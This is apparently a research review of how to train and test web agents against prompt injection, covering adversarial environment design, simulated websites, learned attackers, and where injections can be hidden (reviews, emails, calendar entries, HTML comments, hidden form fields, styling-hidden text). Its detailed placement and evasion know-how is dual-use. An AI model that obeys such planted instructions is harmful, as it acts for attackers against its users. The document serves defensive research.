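Take an agent that always resists nine of ten equally frequent techniques and always obeys the tenth. Its average attack success rate is 10%. An attacker who tries the techniques in random order will find the tenth after 5.5 attempts on average and ten at most, and from then on wins every time. Now take a second agent that obeys each of the ten techniques 15% of the time. Its average is worse, at 15%, but no choice of technique gets an attacker above 15% on a single attempt. (The second agent is hardly safe either, as ten independent attempts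 would succeed at least once about 80% of the time.)

Minimising the average favours the first agent. A worst-case objective favours the second:

- minimise over θ: the maximum over λ of L(θ, λ)

Random training would still tend to correct the first agent's weakness. The tenth technique makes up a tenth of the attacks and causes all of the failures, so further training would concentrate on it. The greater danger is a technique that is rare in the training data or missing from it. If it made up one attack in a thousand, the average attack success rate would be 0.1%, which looks excellent, but an attacker who found it would still succeed every time.

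*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general example of the problem. There are five environments, and any score of 75 or more counts as a success. One policy scores 75 in all five. Each of five other policies scores 100 in four environments and 0 in the remaining one, which differs for each policy. With equal weights, the policies that sometimes fail average 80 and beat the one that never does. Changing the weights doesn't help, because for any fixed set of weights at least one of the five still averages 80 or more. To favour the reliable policy, the choice of environments has to depend on the policy in training.

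### Choosing the environments

Dennis and colleagues call the general problem unsupervised environment design. The developer supplies an environment with some features left open, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and an algorithm sets them as the agent learns. The simplest such algorithm is domain randomization, which sets them at random without regard to the agent. The opposite extreme is an adversary that sets them to minimise the agent's score. In the maze experiments, random placement rarely produced anything like a corridor, and the adversary learned to wall off the goal, which taught the agent nothing.

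An attacker with full control of a training page could do much the same to a web agent. If the attacker deleted the kettle's price, the agent would fail no matter how well it resisted injections.

To fix this, Dennis and colleagues reward the adversary for regret, which is the best score any policy could get in an environment minus the score the agent's policy gets. Every policy has zero regret in an impossible maze because none could do better. In practice nobody knows the best possible score, so they train a second agent and use its score instead. Both agents learn alongside the adversary, which looks for environments where the second agent does well and the first does not.

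In this invented example, an agent scores 1 for finishing the kettle task without buying the tea towel, and 0 otherwise.

| Page | Agent in training | Second agent | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude injection in a review | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Injection presented as a shop rule | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Kettle price missing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that only wanted low scores would be equally happy with the last two pages. One that maximises regret picks the shop rule.

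Dennis and colleagues then tested the agents on human-designed mazes that none of them had seen. In one called Labyrinth, agents trained with regret reached the goal in 40% of trials, those trained against the score-minimising adversary in 10%, and those trained on random mazes in none. In a harder maze, the agents trained with regret reached the goal in 18% of trials and the other two groups in none.

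The method can miss injections that fool both agents, because the estimated regret is then zero and the adversary gets no reward for using that page. Two agents built on the same language model may well share their worst weaknesses.

Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*, applied the idea to websites. Their adversary builds a site from 40 ready-made blocks. Twenty-six are active, meaning they add something to the user's instruction. A "first name" box, for example, gives the agent a first name to enter. The other 14, such as footers and product carousels, are passive and serve mostly as clutter. The adversary decides how many pages to make, then repeatedly picks a block and a page to put it on, or skips a turn.

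The original regret method failed to learn here, because two agents with similar scores gave the adversary almost no signal. Gur and colleagues changed it so that whichever agent does better on a site sets the standard:

- regret = max(R₁, R₂) − ½(R₁ + R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the two agents' total rewards. If one agent gets 1 and the other −1, the regret is 1; if they tie, it is 0. A second change discourages the adversary from adding blocks while both agents are failing and encourages it once they start to succeed. (Dennis and colleagues had tried a similar flexible rule in their mazes and found it worse than the fixed one, so neither version is best everywhere.)

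The test sites covered logging in, entering an address, paying, booking a flight and shopping. Agents trained with the full method did better on all of these tasks than agents trained on randomly assembled sites, and succeeded more than 80% of the time at the easiest of four difficulty levels. The agents were tiny by current standards. *Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 paper that uses the same kind of generated site, reports a navigation network with 104,501 parameters, whereas even small language models have billions.

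None of the 40 blocks contains an attack. A review with a planted injection could be another block, and the adversary could then learn which surroundings make the injection hardest to resist. The adversary would still only rearrange attacks that someone had already written. *AdvSim2Real* goes further by training its web agent against an adaptive attacker.

### Randomized screens and tools in 2026

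Recent studies of randomization in software agents deal with accidents and changes of appearance, and their results are mixed.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which used reinforcement learning to retrain a small tool-using model, with 3 billion parameters, on about 4,000 examples containing random faults such as typing errors, duplicate tool names and misleading tool descriptions. A comparison model had the same training on clean examples. Misleading descriptions lowered the comparison model's accuracy by 45 percentage points, and that of the model trained on faults by 33. Errors such as time-outs, which were absent from both models' training, lowered accuracy by 32 and 23 points respectively. Duplicate tool names lowered both models' accuracy by about the same amount, even though one had trained on them. Accuracy on clean examples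 hardly differed between the two.

A further test compared training on related faults with training on the tested fault itself. The comparison model got 18.8% right on misleading descriptions. Training on the other kinds of fault raised that to 23.0%, and including misleading descriptions in a training set of the same size raised it to 30.3%. Training on varied faults therefore helped with an unfamiliar one, but much less than training on it directly. If injections work the same way, random layouts and fonts will not make up for injection techniques missing from the training data.

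Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Perturbed*, got a worse result on screenshots. They varied the style, zoom and text size in archived copies of real web pages, then asked models to find where to click. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on almost 25,000 such examples lowered its accuracy on zoomed-out pages from 85.3% to 77.2% when the instruction named the target directly. Training on unrandomized data from other collections also made the model worse, so the training method, which adjusted only 0.042% of the parameters, is probably at fault.

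In their tests of three models before any fine-tuning, random restyling changed the outcome in 698 of 4,680 cases, from right to wrong in 378 and from wrong to right in 320. Average accuracy barely changed because these shifts nearly canceled out, but an attacker who controlled the page's style could choose a style from the 378 cases where restyling made the model fail.

Two projects generate whole websites, without injections, for training agents. The agents that Chae and colleagues trained on copied sites could also handle unfamiliar ones, and they improved as the number of training sites grew. *InfiniteWeb* (2026) also reports better performance with more generated data. But adding sites increases both variety and the amount of practice, so neither result shows what the variety contributed.

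No study found so far isolates the effect of page randomization on resistance to injections. A fairly simple experiment could do this by training two copies of one agent on the same injections and the same number of tasks, one on a single page design and the other on randomized designs. It would then test both on unfamiliar sites against a fixed set of attacks and an adaptive attacker, with injection-free control pages to measure ordinary task completion. For now, the case for randomizing pages rests on the robotics results and on the expectation that it will remove shortcuts.

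## Can a language model simulate the website during training?

Training on thousands of varied pages is practical only if each page takes little work to make. A coded copy of a site takes time to build and supports only the tasks its functions allow. A web world model instead predicts each next page, so a developer can simulate any invented task or injection without building a working site.

### Predicting the next page

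Suppose an agent on the kettle page clicks "Reviews". A real shop would fetch the reviews from a database. A world model instead takes the user's task, the earlier pages and the click as input, and writes a reviews page that fits them. If the agent then adds a kettle to the basket, the model has to infer from the text so far that the next page should show it there.

Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *WebWorld*, write the prediction like this:

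- sₜ₊₁ ~ P(I, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₜ, aₜ)

The model predicts the next page from the instruction, the pages so far and the agent's actions. During training, the researchers adjusted it to make the page that actually followed each action more probable. They used 1.06 million samples, slightly over half of which are chat, question-answering and page-description exercises rather than recorded browsing. The model mostly reads and writes accessibility trees and produces no screenshots.

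A developer plants an injection by asking the model to include one in the next page. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a newer simulator that covers the web and six other settings. The paper uses similar requests to make an agent's work harder, for example by having the simulator return only part of a result.

Researchers had already used simulated websites to train agents on ordinary tasks. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used simulated pages and rewards for reinforcement learning. *WebEvolver* (2025) trained the agent and the simulator together. *DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mixed simulated runs with recordings of real ones.

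Ding and colleagues trained a language model on web pages, then used it to simulate websites for training an agent. The agent completed 31.0% of the tasks on WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites, up from 15.8% before this training. When they used the same language model as the simulator without first training it on web pages, the agent completed only 20.9%.

The simulator matched the real outcome for 97% of actions that changed part of a page, but for actions that opened a new page, about 12% of its predictions were completely wrong. Each prediction becomes input to the next, so errors build up, and simulated runs of four or five steps gave the best training. Agents trained only on simulated runs tended to do worse than the agent they started from.

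*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text world models, calls this problem hallucination drift, in which the predicted pages look less like any real site as the agent strays further from the simulator's training data. *From Word to World* (2025) reports more drift with weaker agents, because they take odd actions. Prompt injections may well have the same effect, since they are meant to make an agent do something odd.

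### Stage one: tasks the agent solves half the time

*AdvSim2Real*, from October 2026, is the main attempt to train a web agent against injections inside a world model. It uses five models:

| Role | Model | When it trains |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | WebWorld-14B, from Xiao and colleagues | Never |
| Judge of each run | Qwen3.8-27B | Never |
| Web agent | Qwen3.5-4B | Both stages |
| Task generator | Qwen3.5-4B | First stage |
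| Attacker | Qwen3.5-4B | Second stage |

The researchers froze the simulator and the judge so that both would stay the same for every version of the agent. All five models are from the Qwen family, so they may share some blind spots.

The first stage has no injections. It repeats these steps three times:

1. The task generator writes a batch of tasks, each consisting of a goal and a starting page.
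2. The agent attempts each task several times in the simulator (six times in one recorded run), and the judge marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. Training rewards the generator for tasks that the agent solves about half the time.
4. The updated generator writes new tasks, and the agent trains on fresh attempts at them, with a reward of +1 for success and −1 for failure.

If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the generator's basic reward is q(p) = 1 − 2|p − ½|. For example:

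- p = 0.5 gives q = 1 − 2 × 0 = 1
- p = 0.9 gives q = 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2

The generator gets no reward for a task that the agent always solves, or for one that it never solves, which may be impossible. The generator also loses some reward for writing tasks that closely resemble others in the batch.

The reward peaks at a 50% success rate because the agent learns by comparing its attempts at the same task. It learns nothing if all six attempts succeed or all six fail, which happens about 3% of the time when the true success rate is 50% and 53% of the time when it is 90%. In the first agent update of the recorded run, 178 of 300 groups of attempts provided no training signal because the rewards within each group were identical. Dennis and colleagues' regret method is also meant to find tasks of useful difficulty, but it requires a second agent.

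### Stage two: attacks that turn success into failure

The second stage freezes the task generator and trains the attacker and the agent in turn, again for three rounds. The researchers first collect several clean runs of each task that the agent solves at least half the time. The attacker reads the goal and the starting page, then proposes an instruction to inject and the step at which it should appear. It also names a marker, text that should be visible if the injection reaches the page.

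The program then replays each saved run up to that step. It asks the simulator to include the injection in the next page, and the agent continues from there. The attacker earns credit only for what the researchers call a success flip, in which a run that succeeded cleanly now fails. Leaving out a small penalty for repetitive attacks, the reward is:

- (clean successes that now fail, with the injection on the page) ÷ (all clean successes)

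Say the agent fills in an order form for a kettle six times without an attack and succeeds five times. With the injection, four of those five runs fail, but in one of the four the injection never appeared on the page. The attacker's reward is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. The sixth run doesn't count because it failed without an attack. If the attacker were rewarded for every failure, it could get a high reward by picking tasks the agent would fail anyway.

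Some flips still happen by chance, because a replayed run can go differently for reasons unrelated to the injection. In later tests on matched pairs of runs, 29.1% of pairs succeeded in the clean run and failed in the attacked run, while 5.5% did the reverse. The second figure roughly indicates how much outcomes vary by chance.

Finally, the agent trains on a mixture with target proportions of one half new attacks, one quarter attacks from earlier rounds and one quarter clean tasks. The earlier attacks are meant to keep the agent from forgetting how to resist them.

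### Results on 150 forms

The test set has 150 form-filling tasks, such as choosing a shipping priority or correcting a billing record. Every page includes the records and rules needed to work out the answer. Each also has two fields that must stay unchanged and two buttons, "Save draft" and "Reset all", that the agent must never press. In one test, the page contained an injected instruction to press "Reset all". The untrained agent pressed it, while the trained agent ignored the instruction and finished the form.

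The agent has 12 actions per task. At test time the attacker reads each page during the run and may inject once. The figures below are percentages of tasks that the judge marked complete in the simulator. The column for learned attackers is an average over the three versions saved during the second stage. Kimi-K3 is a much stronger model that took no part in training.

| Agent | Clean completion | Attacked, learned attackers | Attacked, Kimi-K3 |
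|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74.89 | 48.07 | 23.00 |
| After stage one | 79.33 | 54.34 | Not tested |
| After both stages | 81.33 | 57.48 | 30.72 |
| Stage two only | 76.67 | 57.04 | Not tested |
| Untrained 9B model | 78.22 | 56.96 | Not tested |

After training, the agent completed more tasks both with and without attacks, so it did not become safer by doing less. Better form-filling does not fully explain the gain under attack, because on tasks the agent completed without an attack, its failure rate under attack fell from 40–46% before training to 31–39% after, depending on the attacker. The final 4-billion-parameter agent roughly matches an untrained model more than twice its size.

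These figures measure only task completion, so an agent counts as failing whether it obeys the injection, stops out of caution or gets confused. *AdvSim2Real* reports no attack success rate.

Either training stage alone achieves most of the total 9.41-point gain in task completion under the learned attackers. Stage one, which contains no injections, raised attacked completion by 6.27 points, and stage two, which adds attack training, raised it by another 3.14. Stage two on its own raised it by 8.97 points. Leaving out stage one lowered clean completion by 4.67 points but attacked completion by only 0.44, which is less than the variation between test runs. In that comparison, both the agent and the task generator started from the untrained model and computing time was not equalised, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the task generator.

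The 3.14-point gain from stage two is also uncertain. The researchers tested each agent three times but trained it only once, and the stage-one agent's results had a standard deviation of about 3 points across tests. The gain shrank with each newer version of the attacker, from 5.78 points against the first to 2.54 against the second and 1.11 against the third. Fifty of the 150 test tasks are close variants of eight others, so the test set is less varied than its size suggests.

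Kimi-K3 did far more damage than the learned attackers. Training raised the agent's success rate from 23.00% to 30.72%, a relative improvement of about a third, but the trained agent still failed nearly 70% of the tasks with at most one injection in each. Part of the improvement may come from the agent getting stuck less often. The untrained agent used up its 12 actions without reporting back in 28.3% of runs, compared with about 15% for the trained one.

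It is also unclear which stage helped against Kimi-K3. The completion rate under attack was already 29.67% after the first round of attack training and hardly rose after that. The researchers never tested the agent against Kimi-K3 after stage one, so ordinary form-filling practice in that stage could account for much of the gain.

### The same forms in a real browser

To test whether what the agent learned in the simulator was useful outside it, the researchers converted the 150 starting pages to HTML and opened them in Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome. This test included no injections. A program checked the submitted form, and a run passed only if every required value was correct, the protected fields were unchanged and the agent had not pressed a forbidden button.

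Strict success rose from 25.56% for the untrained agent to 44.44% after stage one. The same judge also marked the browser runs, which helps to show where the simulator's much higher scores came from:

| Agent | Simulator, marked by judge | Browser, marked by judge | Browser, strict check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74.9% | 31.1% | 25.6% |
| After stage one | 79.3% | 49.8% | 44.4% |

The judge's scores were only about 5 points too high when it read real browser pages. Most of the gap appears when the simulator replaces the browser. The simulator's predictions are one likely cause, but the two set-ups also differ in how they present pages and handle badly formed actions. The browser rejected some commands that the simulator had accepted, but at most 2.9% of runs failed for that reason alone.

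The agent improved by 19 points in the browser, compared with 4 in the simulator, so an inaccurate simulator can still teach real skills. The agent mainly learned to finish, as the share of runs in which it never submitted the form fell from 16.2% to 2.0%. It still submitted at least one wrong value in half of its runs.

One type of task asks for the cheapest option that meets several conditions. Each version of the agent attempted these tasks 60 times in the browser and never passed. In the simulator, the judge had accepted between 40% and 58% of attempts.

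The researchers ran the untrained agent and the three versions from stage one in the browser, but no agent from stage two. The browser results are good evidence that skill at filling in forms carries over, but they don't show whether resistance to injections does. Testing that would not be especially hard, because the forms already work in Chromium. A program could insert a notice partway through a run, and the existing check could score the result.

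### When the simulator gets the page wrong

Chen and colleagues argue that training pages should be varied and informative, and that actions on them should have sensible consequences, but that the pages don't have to be perfectly realistic. The browser improvements from stage one support that view for ordinary tasks. Attacks are harder to simulate because a small change in wording can determine whether an injection works.

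A shop's page normally shows a customer's review exactly as the customer wrote it. WebWorld rewrites the attacker's request in the style of the page and softens or drops requests that seem implausible. The learned attackers requested an injection in 67% to 81% of test runs, depending on the version, but their exact marker text was visible in fewer than 0.5% of runs. With Kimi-K3, the marker text was visible in 72% to 81%.

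An injection may have been present even if its marker was missing, since the simulator may have paraphrased it. During training, a marker counted as present if at least 60% of its longer words appeared. The judge accepted 41% to 54% of the runs with a request and 73% to 76% of those without, but the attacker chose when to inject, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The results against the learned attackers therefore measure resistance to whatever the simulator produced in response to each request, and they include many runs with no request. Among runs with a request, attacked completion rises from 41.75% to 49.45%, compared with a rise from 48.07% to 57.48% across all runs. The Kimi-K3 results are better evidence because most of those injections reached the page. They reached it more often for the final agent (80.9%) than for the untrained one (72.3%), so missing injections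 don't explain the improvement.

The simulator can also remove controls that the task needs. If it adds the injected notice but leaves out the "Submit" button, no agent can finish the form. The success-flip reward is based on comparing the attacked run with a clean one, regardless of whether the attacked task is still possible. The attacker can therefore earn full reward for breaking the page, much like the maze adversary that walled off the goal. Such failures make the agent look less resistant than it is, and the agent learns little from them because every attempt fails.

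A third error is that the simulator sometimes displays a value the agent never entered, so a form can appear complete when the agent has skipped a field. This inflates completion rates both with and without attacks, and training may reward the agent for skipping fields. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that WebWorld has a related tendency to predict overly optimistic results that suit the agent's action.

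Language models in general have difficulty keeping track of changed values. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven large models could predict a software tool's reply and new state, given its full current state and the code for each action. The models almost always predicted the state correctly when nothing changed. When one or two values changed, DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted the reply exactly in 80% of cases but the new state in only 22%. A simulator's reply can therefore look right while the state behind it is wrong. These tests covered tools, not web pages, and required an exact match.

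Some of these errors would raise the 57.48% figure and others would lower it, and nobody has measured how large they are, so the figure is not a reliable estimate of how often the agent would finish its task under attack on a real site. Comparing two agents in the same simulator is more reliable, but training could still teach an agent to exploit that simulator's mistakes. The browser test shows that stage one taught the agent more than that, but there is no such test for stage two.

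### A judge that reads the attack

The judge bases its verdict on the agent's actions and the simulated pages, including anything the attacker added to them, because there is no real form to check. An injected notice can therefore change the verdict without changing how the agent fills in the form. In 13.4% of the cases where an attack changed the verdict from success to failure, the agent took the same actions as it did without the attack, apart from its final message. For example, after an injected warning, the simulator responded to a click on the submit button with a notice that the submission was blocked, and the agent reported this to the user.

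The attack in that case worked by influencing the simulator, so training the agent to ignore injected instructions would not have helped. An injection could also lead the judge to score the agent too favourably, for instance by saying that the form was complete. *AdvSim2Real* does not measure how often injections affect the simulator or the judge, so some of the change in attacked completion may come from the judge's errors rather than the agent's behaviour.

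The judge also makes obvious mistakes. It accepted two runs that submitted 10,102 and 8,862 when the correct total was 21,042, and it passed all six attempts at another task although none had the right sum. The researchers picked these cases by hand, so they don't show how common such errors are. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), an older comparison of judges for web agents, found that at least 30% of the runs each judge marked as successful were failures. Wrong verdicts can reward an agent for careless arithmetic. They may also distort the task generator's reward, because a task with near-random verdicts will have a success rate near one half and earn almost the full reward.

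Some simulators avoid part of this problem by storing the facts outside the language model. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes AWM, a system that gives each generated environment a database, so a program can check what an action changed. In a simulated shop, a database could hold the prices and the basket while the language model wrote the rest of the page. A program could then insert the tea-towel review word for word and check the basket afterwards, without relying on a model to read the page. But the builder would again have to set up a database for each kind of site, which is some of the work a world model was meant to avoid.

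## In which content, and where on the page, should injections be placed?

The builder of a training page has to choose which content will carry the injection and where in that content to put it, whether the page comes from a template, a recording or a simulator. These choices determine which real attackers the data represents. For example, an agent trained only on injections in shop reviews gets no practice with injections in calendar invitations.

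### Who can write what the agent reads

In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who can't change the agent's code or the user's request, but can post comments and reviews, buy advertisements, or add text to forum posts, emails and shared documents. Outsiders can also get text into search results, code repositories and calendars.

| Carrier | Who can write there | What the agent is usually doing | Where the writer can put text |
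|---|---|---|---|
| Review | Customers, or anyone with an account | Comparing products | Visible text, photos |
| Comment or forum post | Registered users | Summarising a discussion | Visible text, images |
| Email | Anyone who has the address | Sorting or answering mail | Visible or hidden text, attachments |
| Advertisement | Anyone who pays an ad network | Almost anything | Banner, pop-up, image |
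| Shared document | Anyone with editing rights, or the sender | Summarising, looking up figures | Any paragraph or table, hidden text |
| Search result | The owner of a page that ranks well | Choosing a page to open | Title, description |
| Code repository | Maintainers, and often anyone who reports a bug | Fixing or installing software | Readme file, bug report, code comment |
| Calendar entry | Anyone whose invitations the calendar accepts | Planning the day | Title, description |

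An agent reading reviews may be able to spend money, one reading an inbox can send mail, and one reading a repository may run code. The program that checks whether an attack succeeded therefore has to inspect the shopping basket in the first case and the outbox in the second.

Carriers also differ in how many legitimate instructions they contain. Advertisements are mostly commands to buy something. Emails are full of requests, and a user may well tell the agent to do whatever a colleague asked for in their last message. Each carrier therefore needs its own harmless examples, or the agent may learn to treat every request in an email as an attack.

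An injection in a search result can reach an agent that never opens the attacker's page, because search engines often take the result's title and description from the page itself. Calendar entries can also carry injections directly to the agent. *Not an A11y* (2026), which tests agents on Android phones, places an injection in the description of an event that the user has asked the agent to inspect.

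The site's owner may also be the attacker. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) attributes most of the injections found in a large web crawl to site operators. An owner can put text anywhere, including in an HTML comment or a hidden form field, but a customer writing a review normally can't, because shops remove or neutralise any code that customers submit. A builder should leave out combinations that no real attacker could produce, such as a customer review inside a hidden form field.

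### Which page views keep the text

The table gives the usual result for each placement, though results vary with the software that processes the page. Alternative text is the written description of an image for people who can't see it.

| Placement | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible paragraph, footer or table cell | Yes | Yes | Yes | Once in view |
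| Pop-up | Once loaded | Sometimes | While open | While open |
| Text switched off by the page's styling | Yes | Often | No | No |
| Text in the background colour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hidden form field | Yes | Rarely | No | No |
| Alternative text | Yes | Usually | Yes | No |
| HTML comment | Yes | Rarely | No | No |
| Words inside an image | No | No | No | Yes |
| End of a long document | Unless cut off | Unless cut off | Depends on the filter | After scrolling |
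| Later page in the task | Once opened | Once opened | Once opened | Once opened |

Developers like accessibility trees because they are short. In an example from *Building Browser Agents* (2025), one labelled text box takes more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines of the tree. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a filter that shortens the tree further by dropping anything off-screen, hidden by styling or covered by another element. With that filter, the agent doesn't receive an injection at the bottom of a page until it scrolls down.

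Simplifying a page can also remove the signs that an injection was hidden from visitors. Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 language models 100 pages with real injections and asked for summaries. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs on plain text and 1.1% on HTML. Plain text keeps the attacker's words but loses the code that hid them. The gap may overstate this effect, because about a fifth of the HTML runs failed, mostly on pages too long for the model. Accessibility trees can lose similar clues. In an example tree from *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), the attacker's forum post has the same "StaticText" label as the site's name.

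Documents have the same problem. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) covers text that a PDF reader doesn't display but that extraction software still passes to the model. *When Skills Lie* (2026) points out that HTML comments in a Markdown file disappear when software displays the file as a web page, but an agent that reads the raw file still gets them.

An agent learns nothing from an injection it never receives. If the tea-towel request is in an HTML comment and the agent works from screenshots, its input is the same as on the control page. It compares the kettles, leaves the basket alone and earns full reward for resisting an attack it never saw. Unseen injections also make agents look more resistant in tests than they are. If a fifth of the attacks never reach the agent's input, an agent that obeys every injection it reads will have an attack success rate of only 80%.

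The same mistake pushes a guard model towards flagging harmless pages, because the label marks the page as malicious but the guard's input contains no attack. The simplest safeguard is to save exactly what the model received and search it for the injection.

### BrowseSafe, the first large dataset organised by placement

*BrowseSafe*, from November 2025, is the starting point for most of this work. Zhang and colleagues examined 100,000 anonymised outputs from the tools of a browser agent with millions of users, and used them to decide which page structures to copy and what to vary. Their 14,719 pages (11,039 for training and 3,680 for testing) vary the attack along four axes:

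- Attack type is the technique. There are 11, ranging from blunt commands to instructions in another language.
- Goal is what the attacker wants. It varies least, as nearly all the attacks try to send data to the attacker or something similar.
- Placement has five hidden options and five visible ones. The hidden ones are HTML comments, data attributes (custom fields in a page's code), text hidden by styling, hidden form fields, and descriptive attributes such as alternative text. The visible ones are paragraphs, list items, footers, table cells and blockquotes.
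- Linguistic style is explicit, indirect or stealth. Explicit attacks give direct orders, indirect ones sound like standard procedure, and stealth ones avoid every telltale word and read like a routine notice.

Zhang and colleagues tested more than 20 detectors, not agents, on these pages. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of attacks flagged and the share of harmless pages passed. Random guessing scores 50%. The row for paragraphs combines two groups that the paper reports separately.

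| Placement | Attacks in the test set | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Footer | 15 | 69.1% |
| Table cell | 2 | 71.1% |
| Paragraph | 1,028 | 75.2% |
| List item | 9 | 81.3% |
| Descriptive attribute | 105 | 86.8% |
| Text hidden by styling | 169 | 87.4% |
| HTML comment | 127 | 90.9% |
| Hidden form field | 104 | 91.6% |
| Data attribute | 276 | 91.6% |

Attacks in footers and table cells look hardest, but those two figures are based on only 17 attacks. The reliable contrast is between paragraphs, where accuracy was 75%, and hidden placements, where it was 87% to 92%. Location doesn't fully explain this gap, because a language model blended only the visible attacks into the page's own text, which probably disguised them better. Accuracy was lower on disguised attacks, at 78.1% for indirect ones and 75.3% for stealth ones, compared with 84.6% for explicit ones. Isolating the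 effect of placement would require putting the same sentences in both visible and hidden locations.

The harmless distractors, which include ordinary HTML comments and hidden form fields with security tokens, also made a large difference. Average accuracy was about 90% on pages without any (only 44 test pages) and 81% on pages with three, and it stayed near 81% with up to 12. Zhang and colleagues found that detectors trained without such examples just memorised the vocabulary of attacks.

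They also trained a guard of their own, which had an F1 score of 0.904, compared with 0.863 for the best general-purpose model. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of attacks caught, and a perfect detector scores 1. They then retrained the guard several times, each time leaving out one kind of variety and testing on what they had left out:

| Left out of training | F1 on the omitted material |
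|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.905 |
| Some websites | 0.935 |
| Some attack types | 0.863 |
| Some placements | 0.788 |

This is the best evidence that training data for a guard should cover many placements. But if the omitted placements were harder, part of the drop would have occurred even if the guard had trained on them.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) extended this design to 38,675 pairs of attacked and control pages, with 24 attack types and 18 placements. The new placements include email bodies, shared documents, code-hosting pages, the ends of long documents and later pages. Most of the injections came from live websites.

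Each page comes in all four views, and a language model checks that the injection appears in every one. If it doesn't, the pipeline moves the injection and tries again, up to three times. About 30% of the pages from live websites failed at this stage, either because the injection was missing from a view or because the control page didn't look harmless in every view. The check makes comparisons between views fair, but in principle it also excludes attacks that exist in only one view, such as an HTML comment. The dataset still labels 246 injections as HTML comments, so some labels may record where the injection was before the pipeline moved it. A builder training a single agent only has to check the view that agent uses.

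A detector may catch an injection in one view of a page and miss it in another, even when both views contain it. GPT-OSS 20B, prompted without special training, caught 73.7% of attacks in its best text view, but 87.7% when a flag in any of the three text views counted. A guard that will read Markdown should therefore be trained on Markdown.

### Early and late injections

The injected tea-towel request could appear on the first product page or at checkout. By checkout, the agent has a full basket and perhaps the user's card details, so obeying the request could do more harm, but the agent is also less likely to get that far.

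Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, measured how timing affects an injection's success in a small study of an agent that calls software tools and doesn't browse. Each of 20 tasks normally took three tool calls, and the injection arrived in the reply to one particular call. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini:

| Call with the injection | Obeyed | Resisted | Never reached |
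|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Third | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 19 |

The attack success rate falls from 60% to zero mostly because the agent finished before it reached the injection, so the drop doesn't show growing resistance. When the agent did reach an injection, it obeyed 12 out of 18 times at the first call and 4 out of 7 at the second, a small difference. The later rows contain too few encounters to show a trend.

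Mou and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using only locations that an agent had read during the harmless version of the task. Attacks at the earliest of these locations still succeeded more often than attacks at the second earliest or at a random one. Within a single reply, injections in the last field worked best. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), which tests injections meant to enter an agent's long-term memory, reports a different pattern. In one agent, 73.3% of injections succeeded at the top of the text and 59.6% at the bottom. In another, the rates were almost equal, at 87.8% and 86.7%. No position seems to be the most dangerous for every agent, so the training data should vary where injections appear.

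Training on injections that appear late in a task takes more runs, because many runs end before the agent reaches them. If an agent has an 80% chance of continuing from each page to the next, it reaches the fifth page in 0.8⁴, or 41%, of runs, so the builder needs about 244 runs to get 100 encounters there. The builder can write tasks that can't be finished without the fifth page. Another solution, which takes less compute, is to save the state of the shop and the agent's history at checkout and start the training runs from there, much as *AdvSim2Real* replays saved runs up to the step where the attack appears.

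### More combinations than examples

A hypothetical grid with four carriers, five placements and five techniques has 100 cells, so a budget of 1,000 examples allows ten per cell. If the builder also varies three attacker goals and four page views, the grid grows to 1,200 cells. The same budget then leaves at least 200 cells empty, and if the builder fills the grid by random draws, about 520 will be empty.

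Real datasets spread injections unevenly across placements. *BrowseSafe++* has 24 × 18 = 432 combinations of attack type and placement, averaging about 90 pairs each. However, 11,105 of its injections are in ordinary paragraphs, and only 41 are at the end of a long document. Ten of those 41 are in the test set, which leaves 31 training examples to cover 24 attack types. Only 72 injections involve a later page.

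Filling every cell may be unnecessary. Software testers often cover only every pair of choices, such as each placement with each technique and each carrier with each page view. In the invented grid, 25 well-chosen combinations out of 1,200 are enough to do this. Whether this works depends on how well a model can combine what it learned separately. An agent that has resisted injections in calendar entries and, elsewhere, injections posing as shop rules may or may not resist a calendar entry that poses as a rule. The *BrowseSafe* experiment doesn't test this because it left out whole placements rather than combinations.

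### Three ways to spend 1,000 examples

The builder also has to decide how many examples each cell gets. Uniform sampling gives every cell the same number, frequency weighting follows how often each attack occurs in real life, and failure weighting follows how often the current agent obeys. In this invented case there are only four cells:

| Cell | Share of real attacks | Attack success rate now | Uniform | By frequency | By failure |
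|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review, visible paragraph | 70% | 5% | 250 | 700 | 50 |
| Email, visible paragraph | 25% | 10% | 250 | 250 | 100 |
| Shared document, end of text | 4% | 25% | 250 | 40 | 250 |
| Calendar entry, later page | 1% | 60% | 250 | 10 | 600 |

Assume that every 250 examples halve the attack success rate in their own cell and have no effect elsewhere. Training then gives these results:

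| Sampling | Average over real attacks | Worst cell |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.6% | 60% |
| Uniform | 3.8% | 30% |
| By frequency | 3.2% | 58% |
| By failure | 5.6% | 12.5% |

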